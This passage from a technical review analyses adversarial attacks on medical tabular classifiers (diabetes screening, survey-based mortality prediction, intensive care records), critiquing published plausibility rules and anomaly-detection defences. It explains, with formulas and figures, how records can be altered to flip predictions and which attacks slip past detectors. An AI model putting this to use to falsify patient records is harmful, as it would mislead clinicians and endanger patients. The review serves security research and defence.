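where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $v$ holds an importance weight for each feature. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists feature by feature. The first term shrinks as the prediction approaches $t$, the second grows as important features change, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. If glucose had a weight of 0.8 and skinfold thickness a weight of 0.1, changing glucose by 0.1 would cost as much as changing skinfold thickness by 0.8. The attacker repeatedly steps downhill on $g$ and clips every value to the lowest and highest in the dataset. Of all the rows that changed the prediction, the attacker keeps the one with the smallest weighted change.

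The method assumes that an expert looks mainly at the features that predict the outcome, and that the model also relies on features the expert neglects. This is doubtful for a screening record with eight values, which a doctor can read in a few seconds, though it may hold for a loan form with dozens of fields. The clipping limits values to a range taken from the data rather than from medical knowledge.

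### Five attacks on one diabetes dataset

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues tried LowProFool and four attacks from image research on medical data. Their diabetes dataset covers 768 women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over. Its eight numeric features are number of pregnancies, glucose two hours into a tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, triceps skinfold thickness, insulin, body mass index, a family history score, and age. They trained a logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier (which also separates the classes with a weighted sum) and a small neural network. All three were right about 75 to 77 percent of the time.

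Two of the image attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), keep the change within a fixed bound. PGD takes many small steps, while FGSM takes a single large one. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), have no bound and search for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. DeepFool treats the model's decision boundary as flat and moves the record to the nearest point on it. C&W balances the size of the change against the margin by which the model still scores its original answer above any other.

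In 14 of the 15 combinations of attack and model, the success rate on this dataset was between 71.9 and 78.1 percent, which is probably about as high as it could go. He and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions after the attack by the number of all attacked records, including those the model got wrong beforehand. (The percentages fit 128 records, out of 154 set aside for testing.) An attack that reversed every prediction would correct those earlier errors, so its success rate would equal the model's original accuracy. The results are so close to that accuracy that the attacks seem to have reversed nearly every prediction.

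The exception was C&W against the support vector classifier, which had a success rate of 25.8 percent. The attack barely altered those records, so nearly all of these successes are probably errors the model would have made without it.

He and colleagues report the altered values for two women whom the logistic regression had classified as not diabetic. All three attacks shown changed the prediction to diabetes.

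| Patient and version | Glucose (mg/dL) | Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | Skinfold (mm) | Insulin (mIU/L) | Body mass index | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 19, original | 86 | 68 | 28 | 71 | 30.2 | 24 |
| C&W | 136.0 | 63.9 | 29.2 | 69.3 | 43.2 | 24.3 |
| DeepFool | 159.5 | 62.2 | 30.2 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 32.7 |
| LowProFool | 199.0 | 56.2 | 32.6 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 41.7 |
| No. 57, original | 74 | 68 | 28 | 45 | 29.7 | 23 |
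| C&W | 136.9 | 62.8 | 29.7 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 23.2 |
| DeepFool | 191.9 | 58.7 | 31.6 | 13.4 | 59.9 | 36.9 |
| LowProFool | 199.0 | 55.5 | 32.8 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 41.7 |

He et al. compared these values with ranges from the medical literature. They accepted 16 to 166 for insulin and 16.1 to 31.1 mm (23.6 ± 7.5) for skinfold thickness. DeepFool and LowProFool both pushed patient 57 outside both ranges, and LowProFool also pushed the other woman outside the skinfold range. For glucose, blood pressure and body mass index, they listed clinical categories, such as below 140 for normal glucose and 200 or more for diabetes. These categories have no upper limit, so no value could be too high for them. They still judged patient 57's altered body mass indexes of 59.9 and 67.1 unrealistic.

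These ranges mostly describe healthy people, so they are a poor basis for judging records in a dataset where many of the women are ill. The skinfold range looks like an average plus or minus one standard deviation, which typically excludes about a third of the people it comes from. The dataset contains a skinfold of 99 mm, an insulin level of 846 and a body mass index of 67.1. One of the surgical patients in the previous section had a body mass index of 94.3.

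A clinician would reject the change itself. At a height of 1.60 m, patient 57 would have gone from 76 kg to 172 kg and aged by almost 19 years. He et al. checked for changes to immutable features only in three non-medical datasets, so they did not count age changes in the diabetes dataset.

LowProFool, which is designed to make inconspicuous changes, raised glucose to 199 and body mass index to 67.1, the highest values in the dataset, and only the clipping stopped them from going higher. Its penalty should have protected these two features most, because they have the largest weights in the logistic regression and the strongest correlations with the diagnosis. But the penalty discourages changes to important features without forbidding them, and changing these two was also the quickest way to change the prediction. The method needs a model that relies on features an expert ignores, so it was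 poorly suited to this one, which relied on features a doctor would look at.

A doctor who read a row with a glucose of 199 and a body mass index of 67 would also suspect diabetes, so the prediction is reasonable for those values, even though it is wrong for the woman.

Some of the damage was also unnecessary. For a linear model with score $w\cdot x+b$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

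$$r=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so glucose and body mass index change most. DeepFool should find exactly this perturbation, yet C&W succeeded with smaller changes for both women. DeepFool must have overshot, perhaps because it used the model's curved probability output instead of its linear score. An attacker would therefore not need values as strange as those in DeepFool's rows, although even C&W added 13 points to one woman's body mass index and 16 to the other's.

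### What a bound of 0.3 means in kilograms

FGSM and PGD could move every scaled feature by up to 0.3. He and colleagues do not state how they scaled the features, but their results point to min-max scaling. Against the logistic regression, LowProFool's largest change to a record averaged 0.52. In the two examples above, its largest changes were rises in glucose of 113 and 125, which are 0.57 and 0.63 of the observed range. Each rise would be more than three standard deviations.

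On that reading, the bound converts easily into ordinary units. For a woman of height $h$, the bound on body mass index allows a change in weight of

$$\Delta\text{weight}=\varepsilon\,(\max-\min)\,h^2=0.3\times 67.1\times 1.60^2\approx 51.5\ \text{kg}$$

if she is 1.60 m tall. Patient 19 would weigh 77 kg at that height, and an attacker could record anything from 26 to 129 kg. The loosest change limit among the weight-cleaning rules in the previous section was 45 kg.

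The observed ranges below come from SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, a copy that a research group at the University of Granada distributes.

| Feature | Lowest and highest value | Change allowed by a bound of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 0 to 17 | 5.1 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 0 to 199 | 59.7 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 0 to 122 | 36.6 |
| Skinfold thickness (mm) | 0 to 99 | 29.7 |
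| Insulin (mIU/L) | 0 to 846 | 253.8 |
| Body mass index | 0 to 67.1 | 20.1 |
| Family history score | 0.078 to 2.42 | 0.70 |
| Age (years) | 21 to 81 | 18 |

An attacker could use all eight allowances at once. The altered record could then show that a patient had gained 50 kg, aged 18 years and had five more pregnancies since her last visit, which any clinic would notice.

Several of the ranges start at zero, which cannot be right for a living patient's blood pressure or body mass index. The zeros in glucose, blood pressure, skinfold thickness, insulin and body mass index stand for measurements that nobody recorded, although the original description, in a copy at Temple University, lists the number of missing values as "None". RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, calls such zeros physical impossibilities and describes a corrected version of the data.

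The false zeros make the observed range a poor plausibility limit in two ways. Clipping to that range would let an attacker set glucose to zero to hide a case of diabetes. The zeros also stretch the scale, so the same bound of 0.3 allows a larger change. If the lowest genuine body mass index were 18, the bound would shrink from 20.1 points to 14.7 (about 38 kg). The upper end of the range is also weak because it depends on the single heaviest woman in the data. Sun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing outliers before scaling.

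A change limit of 13 kg, roughly what the best history-based check in the previous section would let through, equals 5.1 points of body mass index at a height of 1.60 m, or a bound of 0.076. He and colleagues report no success rates for a bound that tight. They chose 0.3 by trying a range of settings and keeping those that gave the best mix of success and closeness to the original, so the high success rates at 0.3 are partly a result of that selection. C&W gives a rough idea of how a tighter bound would affect success, because it looked for the smallest change that works. Against the logistic regression, its largest change to a record averaged 0.149, about twice the 13 kg bound. Many of its alterations would therefore probably have failed under that limit, though patients already close to the cut-off would still be exposed.

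### Measuring how conspicuous a change is

He and colleagues scored every attack on four measures. Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original, either the straight-line distance or the largest change to any feature. Sparsity is the number of features changed. Sensitivity is the sum of the changes, each divided by its feature's standard deviation, so a given change counts for more in a feature that varies little between patients.

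The measure they call deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features vary together:

$$D(x',x)=\sqrt{(x'-x)^{\top}V^{-1}(x'-x)}$$

Here $V$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose body mass index and skinfold thickness have a correlation of 0.8, and an attacker changes each by one standard deviation. If both rise, the distance is $\sqrt{2/1.8}$, or 1.05. If one rises and the other falls, it is $\sqrt{2/0.2}$, or 3.16. The straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases. The measure works as a soft consistency rule that nobody has to write by hand. It would penalise LowProFool's version of patient 19, whose body mass index more than doubled while her skinfold thickness grew by less than 5 mm.

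He et al. use the formula to compare the altered row with the patient's original row, so a row that would look ordinary for someone else can get a high score.

These are the average results for the logistic regression on the diabetes data:

| Attack | Success rate | Features changed, of 8 | Largest change | Straight-line distance | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.300 | 0.784 | 0.138 | 1.69 |
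| PGD | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.300 | 0.784 | 0.138 | 1.69 |
| C&W | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.194 | 0.272 | 0.050 | 0.48 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.523 | 0.755 | 0.137 | 1.35 |

FGSM and PGD match because the gradient of a linear model points the same way everywhere, so many small steps end where one large step does. C&W achieved the same success rate with a quarter of the straight-line distance, so most of the change the bounded attacks made was unnecessary. Every attack changed nearly every feature, as image attacks do with pixels, whereas a clerk who wanted to avoid attention would more likely change one or two.

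The deviation scores are useful only for comparing attacks. A Mahalanobis distance is always at least as large as the change in any single feature, measured in standard deviations, so it must be at least an eighth of the sensitivity score. For FGSM that minimum is 0.21, but the published deviation score is 0.138. He and colleagues must have scaled the two measures differently, so 0.138 doesn't mean a seventh of a standard deviation.

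### A benchmark of success against subtlety

Much the same group later ran a larger comparison, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which tested five attacks on eleven datasets and four models. Two of the models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The group dropped LowProFool and added the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but has no random starting point. This time they state that they used min-max scaling, and they tried bounds from 0.01 to 1.

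They then fixed one bound for each attack at the point where its success rate stopped rising. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, the most common bound was again 0.3. At these settings, the three attacks usually succeeded but made conspicuous changes. DeepFool mostly succeeded with subtle changes, while C&W's changes were always subtle but it often failed. In the journal version, He and colleagues summarise this as a trade-off in which attacks that bound the largest change succeed more often, and attacks that minimise straight-line distance look more realistic.

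The trade-off is plausible, but the score behind it has a flaw. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the four measures, each of which is lower when the change is subtler. Low values dominate a harmonic mean, so one good result can outweigh three bad ones. An attack with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 has an ordinary average of 0.46 but a harmonic mean of 0.16, which is below the 0.181 threshold the benchmark uses for imperceptible changes.

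Only one of the eleven datasets is medical. It holds 569 breast cancer records with 30 numeric features that describe cell nuclei. Every attack changed more than 80 percent of the features. Even DeepFool and C&W, which stayed fairly close to the normal pattern in most other datasets, turned between 67 and 93 percent of the records into statistical outliers by Mahalanobis distance. He and colleagues suggest that this happened because the records are tightly clustered. A more specific reason may be that the columns include the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei, so changing one without adjusting the others to match almost always breaks a strong correlation.

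On the breast cancer data, BIM also became less effective against one of the transformers as its limits loosened, with its success rate falling from about 35 percent to almost zero at the widest bound. The search caused the drop, because the success rate stayed high when He and colleagues used more, smaller steps. A researcher who had tested only the original settings might have concluded that the transformer was robust.

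Neither study included an attack that obeys medical rules. He and colleagues (2024) left out one that takes such rules as an input because their public datasets came without them. The high outlier rate for breast cancer suggests that a statistical filter could catch some of the records those rules would exclude, but this depends on the reference point the filter uses to measure distance. The 2025 preprint measures each altered row's distance from the patient's original row. The journal version defines the distance from the average record, although its formula for the outlier rate still uses the original row. A hospital that doesn't have the original row could only calculate the distance from the average.

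## A mortality questionnaire with 247 medical rules: how limits can be written wrongly

In the single-author preprint *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) wrote 247 medical rules of the kind He and colleagues lacked, then attacked a model within the limits those rules set. The preprint gives enough examples for a reader to check the rules, and several are wrong.

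*Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning* (Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that uses answers to a handful of questions to predict whether an adult will die within four years. The data come from the National Health Interview Survey, for which the US government interviews a new sample of households every year. One network starts with a person's age, sex and race, picks a question, and uses the answer to pick the next. A second network, the guesser, estimates the probability of death from the information so far. It gave 0.906 for an 83-year-old man with no questions asked, and 0.437 for a 48-year-old woman after six questions on subjects such as smoking, kidney trouble and joint pain.

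Liu rebuilt the model with the same 50 inputs and the answers of 182,630 people interviewed from 2005 to 2011. The rebuilt model classified 89 percent of the test cases correctly, and Liu attacked 1,000 of those, chosen at random. Only 4.5 percent of respondents died within four years, so deaths can make up at most about 5 percent of the correct classifications. The attacks therefore mostly made survivors look likely to die. The results show little about how easily someone could hide a dying patient's risk, which would be the more dangerous error.

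### Success rates and perturbation sizes

All six attacks are white-box. Five are the ones He and colleagues used in their benchmark, and the sixth, AutoAttack, combines several attacks. Liu ran each with seven bounds, from 0.1 to 2.0, on a scale where each input ranges from −1 to 1.

| Attack | Average success rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.06% | 18.36% | 57.35% |
| BIM | 40.16% | 21.84% | 66.64% |
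| PGD | 44.63% | 23.20% | 71.76% |
| DeepFool | 48.80% | 27.90% | 79.10% |
| C&W | 53.89% | 27.76% | 85.16% |
| AutoAttack | 64.70% | 36.52% | 91.09% |

Success rose with the bound, so AutoAttack's rate was 36.52 percent at a bound of 0.1 and 91.09 percent at a bound of 2.0. The averages therefore depend on which bounds Liu chose. The denominator is also unclear, because 36.52 percent of 1,000 people is not a whole number. The rates may be averages over repeated runs.

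Liu gives ranges of 18 to 85 for age and 15 to 45 for body mass index, which let us convert the bounds into ordinary units. The weights below are for someone 1.75 m tall.

| Bound | Change in age | Change in body mass index | Change in weight | Can a "no" become a "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 years | 1.5 | 4.6 kg | No |
| 0.3 | 10 years | 4.5 | 14 kg | No |
| 0.5 | 17 years | 7.5 | 23 kg | No |
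| 1.0 | 34 years | 15 | 46 kg | Only halfway |
| 2.0 | 67 years | 30 | 92 kg | Yes |

A bound of 2.0 spans the whole scale, so it limits nothing. Liu defends it in an appendix as medically plausible, but the examples there use changes of only 0.3 to 0.5, such as an age of 45 altered to 55. Liu concedes elsewhere that a clinician would easily notice an age changed from 20 to 60, which even a bound of 1.2 allows.

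Small bounds cause a different problem. Most of the 50 inputs record whether a person gave a particular answer, such as having ever smoked 100 cigarettes. A bound of 0.1 allows a "no" to change from −1 to −0.9, one-twentieth of the way to "yes", which is not an answer anyone can give. Liu does not describe rounding such values to real answers. The successes at 0.1 may come from the few numeric inputs, such as age and body mass index, or they may depend on impossible answers like this.

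### The rules and the repair procedure

The 247 rules fall into five categories, of which Liu sets out three in detail. Physiological bounds are range limits, some of which depend on age. Correlation rules require two features to be about as strongly related as medical knowledge predicts. Conditional rules have the form "if this, then that":

$$x_{\text{diabetes}}=1\ \Rightarrow\ x_{\text{glucose}}>\mu_{\text{glucose}}+\sigma_{\text{glucose}}$$

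Here $\mu$ is the average glucose and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, so the rule requires every diabetic to have clearly raised glucose and would reject patients whose medication controls it. Liu's example of a violation is a diabetic who takes no medication, but the rule doesn't include medication as a condition.

When an altered record breaks a rule, a repair procedure moves it back into the permitted set:

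1. Find every broken rule.
2. Move each offending value to the nearest one its rule accepts.
3. Adjust any other features that depend on the changed values.
4. Check the record again, and repeat if it still breaks a rule.
5. If the repairs stop making progress, search for the permitted record closest to the altered one.

Statistics offices repair contradictory questionnaires in a similar way. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026) gives the example of a household that reports a housing allowance larger than its housing costs. Changing the answer about receiving an allowance from "yes" to "no" removes that contradiction but creates another, because a household with no allowance must leave the amount blank. Massoli also warns that a consistent record can still be inaccurate.

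A statistician has only the record as received, so it makes sense to keep the repaired record close to it. A researcher simulating an attack also has the true record, and the bound limits how far the altered record can be from it. The last step of Liu's procedure does not apply the bound, so a repaired record may be further from the true record than the attack was meant to allow.

The choice of repair can also determine whether the attack works. Suppose an attacker changes a lifelong non-smoker's record to show severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that includes emphysema. Liu's rule requires a COPD patient to have smoked or had harmful exposure at work. Under the appendix, either of two repairs is acceptable, making the disease mild or making the patient a former smoker. Making the disease mild undoes part of the attack, but adding a smoking history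 introduces a second false answer that may well raise the predicted risk further.

### A treatment threshold used as a range limit

Liu caps systolic blood pressure at 140 mmHg for people under 60, 150 from 60 to 79, and 160 from 80. The 140 and 150 caps match the pressures at which a US guideline told doctors to start drug treatment, as summarised in *JNC 8 Guidelines for the Management of Hypertension in Adults* (Armstrong, 2014).

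A treatment threshold is the value at which doctors expect treatment to do more good than harm. Many patients are above it, so a plausibility limit belongs much further out, where a reading is more likely to be an error than a true value. Treatment thresholds and goals also change with medical opinion. The US blood pressure goal is now below 130/80, and nearly four in five American adults with hypertension are above it, according to the American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Data* (2026).

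A systolic cap of 140 would exclude many real people. *Mean Systolic and Diastolic Blood Pressure in Adults Aged 18 and Over* (Wright, Hughes and colleagues, 2011) reports an average systolic pressure of 146 among US adults with untreated hypertension. *Changes in the Prevalence, Treatment and Control of Hypertension in Germany?* reports that about 41 percent of primary care patients aged 45 to 59 had a pressure of 140/90 or more, though some reached only the diastolic threshold.

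Researchers use much wider limits when they clean blood pressure data. *Cohort Profile*, on Madrid residents aged 75 and over, accepts systolic values from 70 to 250, and *Prevalence and risk factors of hypertension in Saudi Arabia* accepts 70 to 270. A Canadian database accepts 50 to 300, although *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* notes that a reading of 290 would be an emergency. *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram* criticises other studies for discarding values above 150 or 165 from data that reached 200.

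Too low a cap makes a model look safer than it is, because the simulated attacker isn't allowed to enter a false reading of 155, even though no nurse would question it. It can also corrupt accurate records, since the repair procedure would lower a true 155 to 140. Liu's own appendix gives a rise from 120 to 144 as a plausible effect of stress, which exceeds the cap for anyone under 60.

### Rules about measurements the survey never took

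The blood pressure cap cannot have affected the results, because the model has no blood pressure input. The survey "does not collect physical measurements or biospecimens", as Galinsky, Medley and colleagues (2024) write in *National Health Interview Survey Follow-up Health Study*. It therefore has no measured glucose either. Liu publishes only examples of the 247 rules, and the list of inputs shows that the model's data could support few of those examples.

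| Published rule or correction | Related inputs in the model |
|---|---|
| Systolic pressure below a cap for age | Age only |
| Diabetes requires raised glucose | Diabetes only |
| Infection goes with fever | None |
| COPD requires smoking or exposure at work | Emphysema and smoking, but no severity or exposure |
| Pregnancy requires a woman aged 15 to 50 | Age, sex, and whether the pregnancy answer is missing |
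| Body mass index must not fall from 35 to 18 at age 25 | Age and body mass index |

The pregnancy input is easy to misread. According to IPUMS NHIS, a database that documents the survey, interviewers asked only women aged 18 to 49 whether they were pregnant. Shaham and colleagues coded missing answers as 999 and then made a separate column for each answer. The pregnancy column among the 50 inputs is "pregnow999", where a 1 should mean that the answer is missing, as it is for every man. Both papers label this column "Currently pregnant". If Liu's rule was based on that label, it would have treated every man in the survey as pregnant.

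Only the body mass index correction clearly fits the data, and it is odd for other reasons. A 25-year-old with an index of 18 is thin, but the value is possible. It is suspicious only when compared with the earlier 35, and the survey interviews each person once. The correction raises the index to 22.5, which Liu calls the healthy minimum for young adults, although the usual figure is 18.5. For someone 1.75 m tall, the drop from 35 to 22.5 is still a loss of 38 kg.

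The questionnaire itself would have supplied better rules. One column records that a person has some limitation and another that they have none, so the two cannot both be true. Self-rated health is split across several columns, and at most one can be true for each person. If a woman's age is changed from 45 to 55, her answer about pregnancy should also be removed. These rules need no medical judgement, and Massoli shows how to derive many such rules from the instructions that determine which questions each person answers.

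### A correlation cannot be checked on one row

Liu writes the correlation rule as

$$\left|\rho(x_i,x_j)-\rho_{\text{expected}}(i,j)\right|<\tau$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two features and $\tau$ the tolerance. A correlation describes how two features vary together across many people. For a single row there is no variation, and the formula divides zero by zero.

*Data Validation* (van der Loo and de Jonge, 2020) sorts rules by the information needed to check them, from a single value to the records of many people. Checking a correlation rule requires many people's records, so a clinic cannot apply it to a single patient's record.

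Even when applied to a whole dataset, the rule would miss a single altered value. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 across 1,000 people, and one person is two standard deviations above average on both. An attacker changes one of those two values to two standard deviations below average. The correlation falls only to about 0.492, which any reasonable tolerance would allow.

The same information can produce a rule for checking a single row. With a correlation of 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average on one feature should be about one above average on the other, with a typical error of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 0.87. The altered value is three standard deviations below that, or about 3.5 typical errors, so a filter could flag it. Researchers can also learn more complicated relations from data, as in the intensive care study described next.

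Rules that make sense separately can also conflict. Van der Loo and de Jonge show how two rules about men's incomes, one requiring more than 2,000 and the other less than 1,000, together silently exclude all men. Liu capped blood pressure at a treatment threshold. A similar cap on glucose could have conflicted with the diabetes rule and excluded every diabetic.

### What the 97.6 percent counts

Liu reports a 97.6 percent success rate in generating clinically plausible records, but this means only that 41 of the 42 combinations of an attack and a bound passed the initial check of physiological bounds. The expected correlations survived in 35 combinations, and 40 complied with all the rules after automatic repair. Liu does not say what share of the 1,000 altered records had to comply for a combination to pass, and reports no review by clinicians.

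The study also includes no run of the same attacks without the rules, so it cannot show how much the rules weakened them. At a bound of 2.0, the rules can have lowered AutoAttack's success rate by at most 8.9 percentage points, because the attack still succeeded 91.09 percent of the time. At a bound of 0.1, they could have lowered it by up to 63 points.

Something may have restrained the attacks, because the reported changes are smaller than FGSM would normally produce. FGSM normally moves every input by the full bound, which would give an average straight-line distance of about 6.3 for 50 inputs. If it changed only the four or so answers the software usually requests, the distance would still be about 1.8, but Liu reports 0.905. The repairs may account for the difference, but so may clipping at the ends of the scale or another way of calculating distance.

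The study shows that an attacker with full knowledge of this model can often change its prediction, but it gives much weaker evidence that the altered records could belong to real people. The choice of attack also matters, since AutoAttack succeeded about twice as often as FGSM on average.

### Questions to ask of a medical limit

A reader can test most claimed medical limits with a few questions:

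- What share of real, unaltered records breaks the rules? Researchers can find out before they run any attack.
- Does the model have every feature the rules mention, and do its codes mean what the rules assume?
- Does the limit mark an incredible value, or only one that a doctor would treat?
- Would a hospital have the information needed to check the rule when the record arrives?
- After repair, is the record still within the stated distance of the true one, and could every value appear on the original form?
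- Does the plausibility rate count patients?
- How often does the same attack succeed with the rules switched off?

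## Intensive care mortality: keeping related values consistent

A patient who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 92 kg has a body mass index of 30.0. If an attacker changes the recorded weight to 101 kg but leaves the index at 30.0, each value is still plausible on its own, but the row is inconsistent because a person of that height and weight has an index of 33.0.

A program can find this contradiction with one calculation, but the attacker can do the same calculation, so the rule only makes them edit one more value. Most relations between values in a hospital record have no exact formula. A patient in shock usually has low blood pressure, a fast pulse and raised lactate, but nobody can compute one of these exactly from the others. An attacker who changes the pulse has to estimate what the other values should be, and so does a hospital that wants to check the row. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues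 built statistical models for both the attacker and the hospital and tested them on intensive care records in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024, revised 2025).

### The intensive care records

The data come from the 2020 Women in Data Science (WiDS) Datathon, a public competition to predict which intensive care patients would die. After cleaning, the dataset held 83,978 patients, of whom 7,915 (9.4 percent) died. Each row had 74 features, including diagnosis codes and first-day measurements such as blood pressure. A domain expert judged that an attacker could change 45 of them, but not the rest, such as age and gender.

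The data cleaning made consistency easier to achieve. Itzhakev and colleagues kept only one feature from each group with correlations above 0.9, which removed the relations that an attack would break most visibly. They also filled most gaps in the numeric columns with the median, so some of the "real" rows contain values that nobody measured. Any model that learns from these rows what a consistent patient looks like also learns from the filled-in values.

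They attacked four models that each combine many decision trees: gradient boosting, LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest. These models were right 77 to 80 percent of the time. The attacks used the records of 1,000 patients whom both the target model and the attacker's own model had classified correctly, so earlier errors don't inflate the success rates. Half of these patients had died, so the study tests whether an attacker can make a dying patient look safe, which Liu's questionnaire study barely tested.

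### Predicting the values that depend on others

Itzhakev and colleagues count five features as dependent on others but name and model only four. Two are the highest and lowest mean blood pressure on the first day, measured by a sensor inside an artery. The other two are APACHE codes for the body system and the diagnosis. APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is a system hospitals use to score how ill an intensive care patient is. Body mass index is not one of the four features.

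An attacker cannot simply recalculate the APACHE values, because they draw on many physiological and clinical observations and the dataset lacks some of these. The attacker has to estimate them from whatever the row does contain. For each dependent feature $d$, the researchers trained a regression model $f_d$ on unaltered records to predict that feature from all the others. Whenever the attack changes the row, the model supplies a new value:

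$$x'_d=f_d(x'_{-d})$$

Here $x'_{-d}$ is the altered row without feature $d$.

The regression model predicts the value for a typical patient with the same other measurements, not a corrected value for this patient. Suppose a man's highest arterial pressure was 110 mmHg, but the model predicts 95 from the rest of his record. Even a trivial change to another column would then reset his pressure to about 95. The new row may look more ordinary than the true one, but anyone who remembers the earlier reading will notice a drop of 15 mmHg that the attack did not need.

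The method suits the two codes even less well. A code number is only a label, so when codes 3 and 7 are about equally likely, a regression model may predict 5, which could stand for an unrelated disease. The published procedure also rounds values before this correction but not after it, so the result may not be a valid code.

The technique also assumes that the dependent features do not depend on each other, and Itzhakev and colleagues leave mutual dependence to future research. Their four features seem to break this assumption, since the lowest pressure can't exceed the highest and a diagnosis belongs to a body system. They don't report running the attacks without the regression step, so the experiment doesn't show how much the step helped.

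### Comparing a record with patients of its predicted class

To defend the hospital, the researchers used anomaly detectors, programs that learn what ordinary records look like and flag the ones that don't fit. Their contribution was to change the group that the detector compares each record with.

If an attacker alters a few values in a survivor's record so that the model predicts death, most of the record still describes somebody who was not very ill. The record is therefore unusual among patients who died, even though it is ordinary in the dataset as a whole, where most patients survived. Class-specific anomaly detection uses this difference. It trains one detector on survivors and another on patients who died, then checks each new record with the detector for the outcome the model predicted.

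They tried two kinds of detector. An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the data at random values of random features and counts the cuts needed to separate a record from the rest, which is fewer for unusual records. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, so a large error suggests an unusual record. The cut-off was the average error plus two standard deviations. The narrow layer had 64 units for 74 features, so it compressed the records only slightly, which may help to explain why the autoencoder generally did worse than the isolation forest.

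The autoencoder wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of unaltered survivors and 3.58 percent of unaltered patients who died, and the researchers set the isolation forest to match those rates. Over the whole dataset, they would produce about 2,600 false alarms. If somebody had altered ten records and the detector caught every one, staff would have to find those ten among roughly 2,600 flagged records.

### Seven attacks on the same patients

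Two of the attacks send many altered versions of a record to the target model and use its predictions to guide further changes. The boundary attack starts from random values that the model already misclassifies, then moves step by step towards the original record while keeping the prediction wrong. HopSkipJump has the same aim but uses the model's predictions to estimate the best direction to move.

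The other five are transfer attacks. The attacker trains a neural network on similar patients, uses its gradients to alter a record until that network gives the wrong answer, and sends the result to the hospital's model once. The five differ only in how the attacker chooses which features to change. In one, the attacker chooses at random, and in the others, the attacker starts with the features that matter most to a tree model they have trained.

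The table gives the range across the four target models. Success rates are out of all 1,000 patients, while detection rates are out of only the successful alterations.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per record | Flagged by isolation forest | Flagged by autoencoder | Flagged by SHAP check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 98.6–99.9% | 902–3,532 | 95–97% | 50–78% | 0.1–29.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 97.9–99.2% | 119,231–121,633 | 20–30% | Rarely above 10–15% | 0.2–19.4% |
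| Transfer, random features | 8.2–21.4% | 1 | 50–65% | Few | 4.0–22.3% |
| Transfer, gradient boosting importance | 31.4–48.5% | 1 | Below 30% | Below 30% | 0.5–17.5% |
| Transfer, LightGBM importance | 16.1–36.1% | 1 | Below 30% | Below 30% | 0.0–4.2% |
| Transfer, XGBoost importance | 30.3–44.7% | 1 | Below 30% | Below 30% | 0.0–6.9% |
| Transfer, random forest importance | 32.2–48.9% | 1 | Below 30% | Below 30% | 0.7–5.6% |

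A hospital cares about alterations that both change the prediction and pass the isolation forest check. Of 100 attempts with the boundary attack, about 99 change the prediction, but only three to five also pass the check. With HopSkipJump, roughly 70 to 80 do both. The two attacks would look equally dangerous if judged only by how often they change the prediction.

HopSkipJump, however, needs 120,000 queries for a single patient. At one query a second, that takes about 33 hours, and any hospital that logs the use of its model would notice. The best transfer attack needs one query, and between 22 and 34 of every 100 attempts would succeed and pass the isolation forest, even if the forest flagged the full 30 percent. The transfer attack is therefore the more realistic threat, provided the attacker has records from a similar population. In this experiment the attacker had as many training records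 as the hospital, which is a generous assumption.

The detection rates are a weaker measure of consistency than they seem. An isolation forest is good at finding records far from the others, but Itzhakev and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtler inconsistencies. It would probably miss the patient at the start of this section, because 101 kg and an index of 30.0 are both ordinary values. The boundary attack was probably detected so often because it left many values far from normal, not because values contradicted each other.

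The last column of the table comes from a check on how each feature contributed to the model's predictions. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. One patient's high predicted risk might come mostly from low blood pressure, and another's mostly from a diagnosis. For each feature and outcome, the researchers recorded the smallest and largest contributions among unaltered training patients. They flagged an altered record if any of its contributions fell outside the corresponding range.

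The check was weak on intensive care records, flagging fewer than 7 percent of successful alterations in 22 of the 28 combinations of attack and model. Comparing patients only with others of the same predicted class raised detection, for example from 5.1 to 19.4 percent against HopSkipJump on the gradient boosting model. Some increase was inevitable, because the range of contributions within one class can't be wider than the range over all patients. A narrower range also flags more real records, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate for this check. They measured the benefit of separating the classes only for SHAP, not for the isolation forest or the autoencoder.

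### Other ways to learn the relations

To use the regression models, someone must specify in advance which features depend on others. Other researchers have tried to learn these relations from the data, using methods based on different assumptions about what a relation is.

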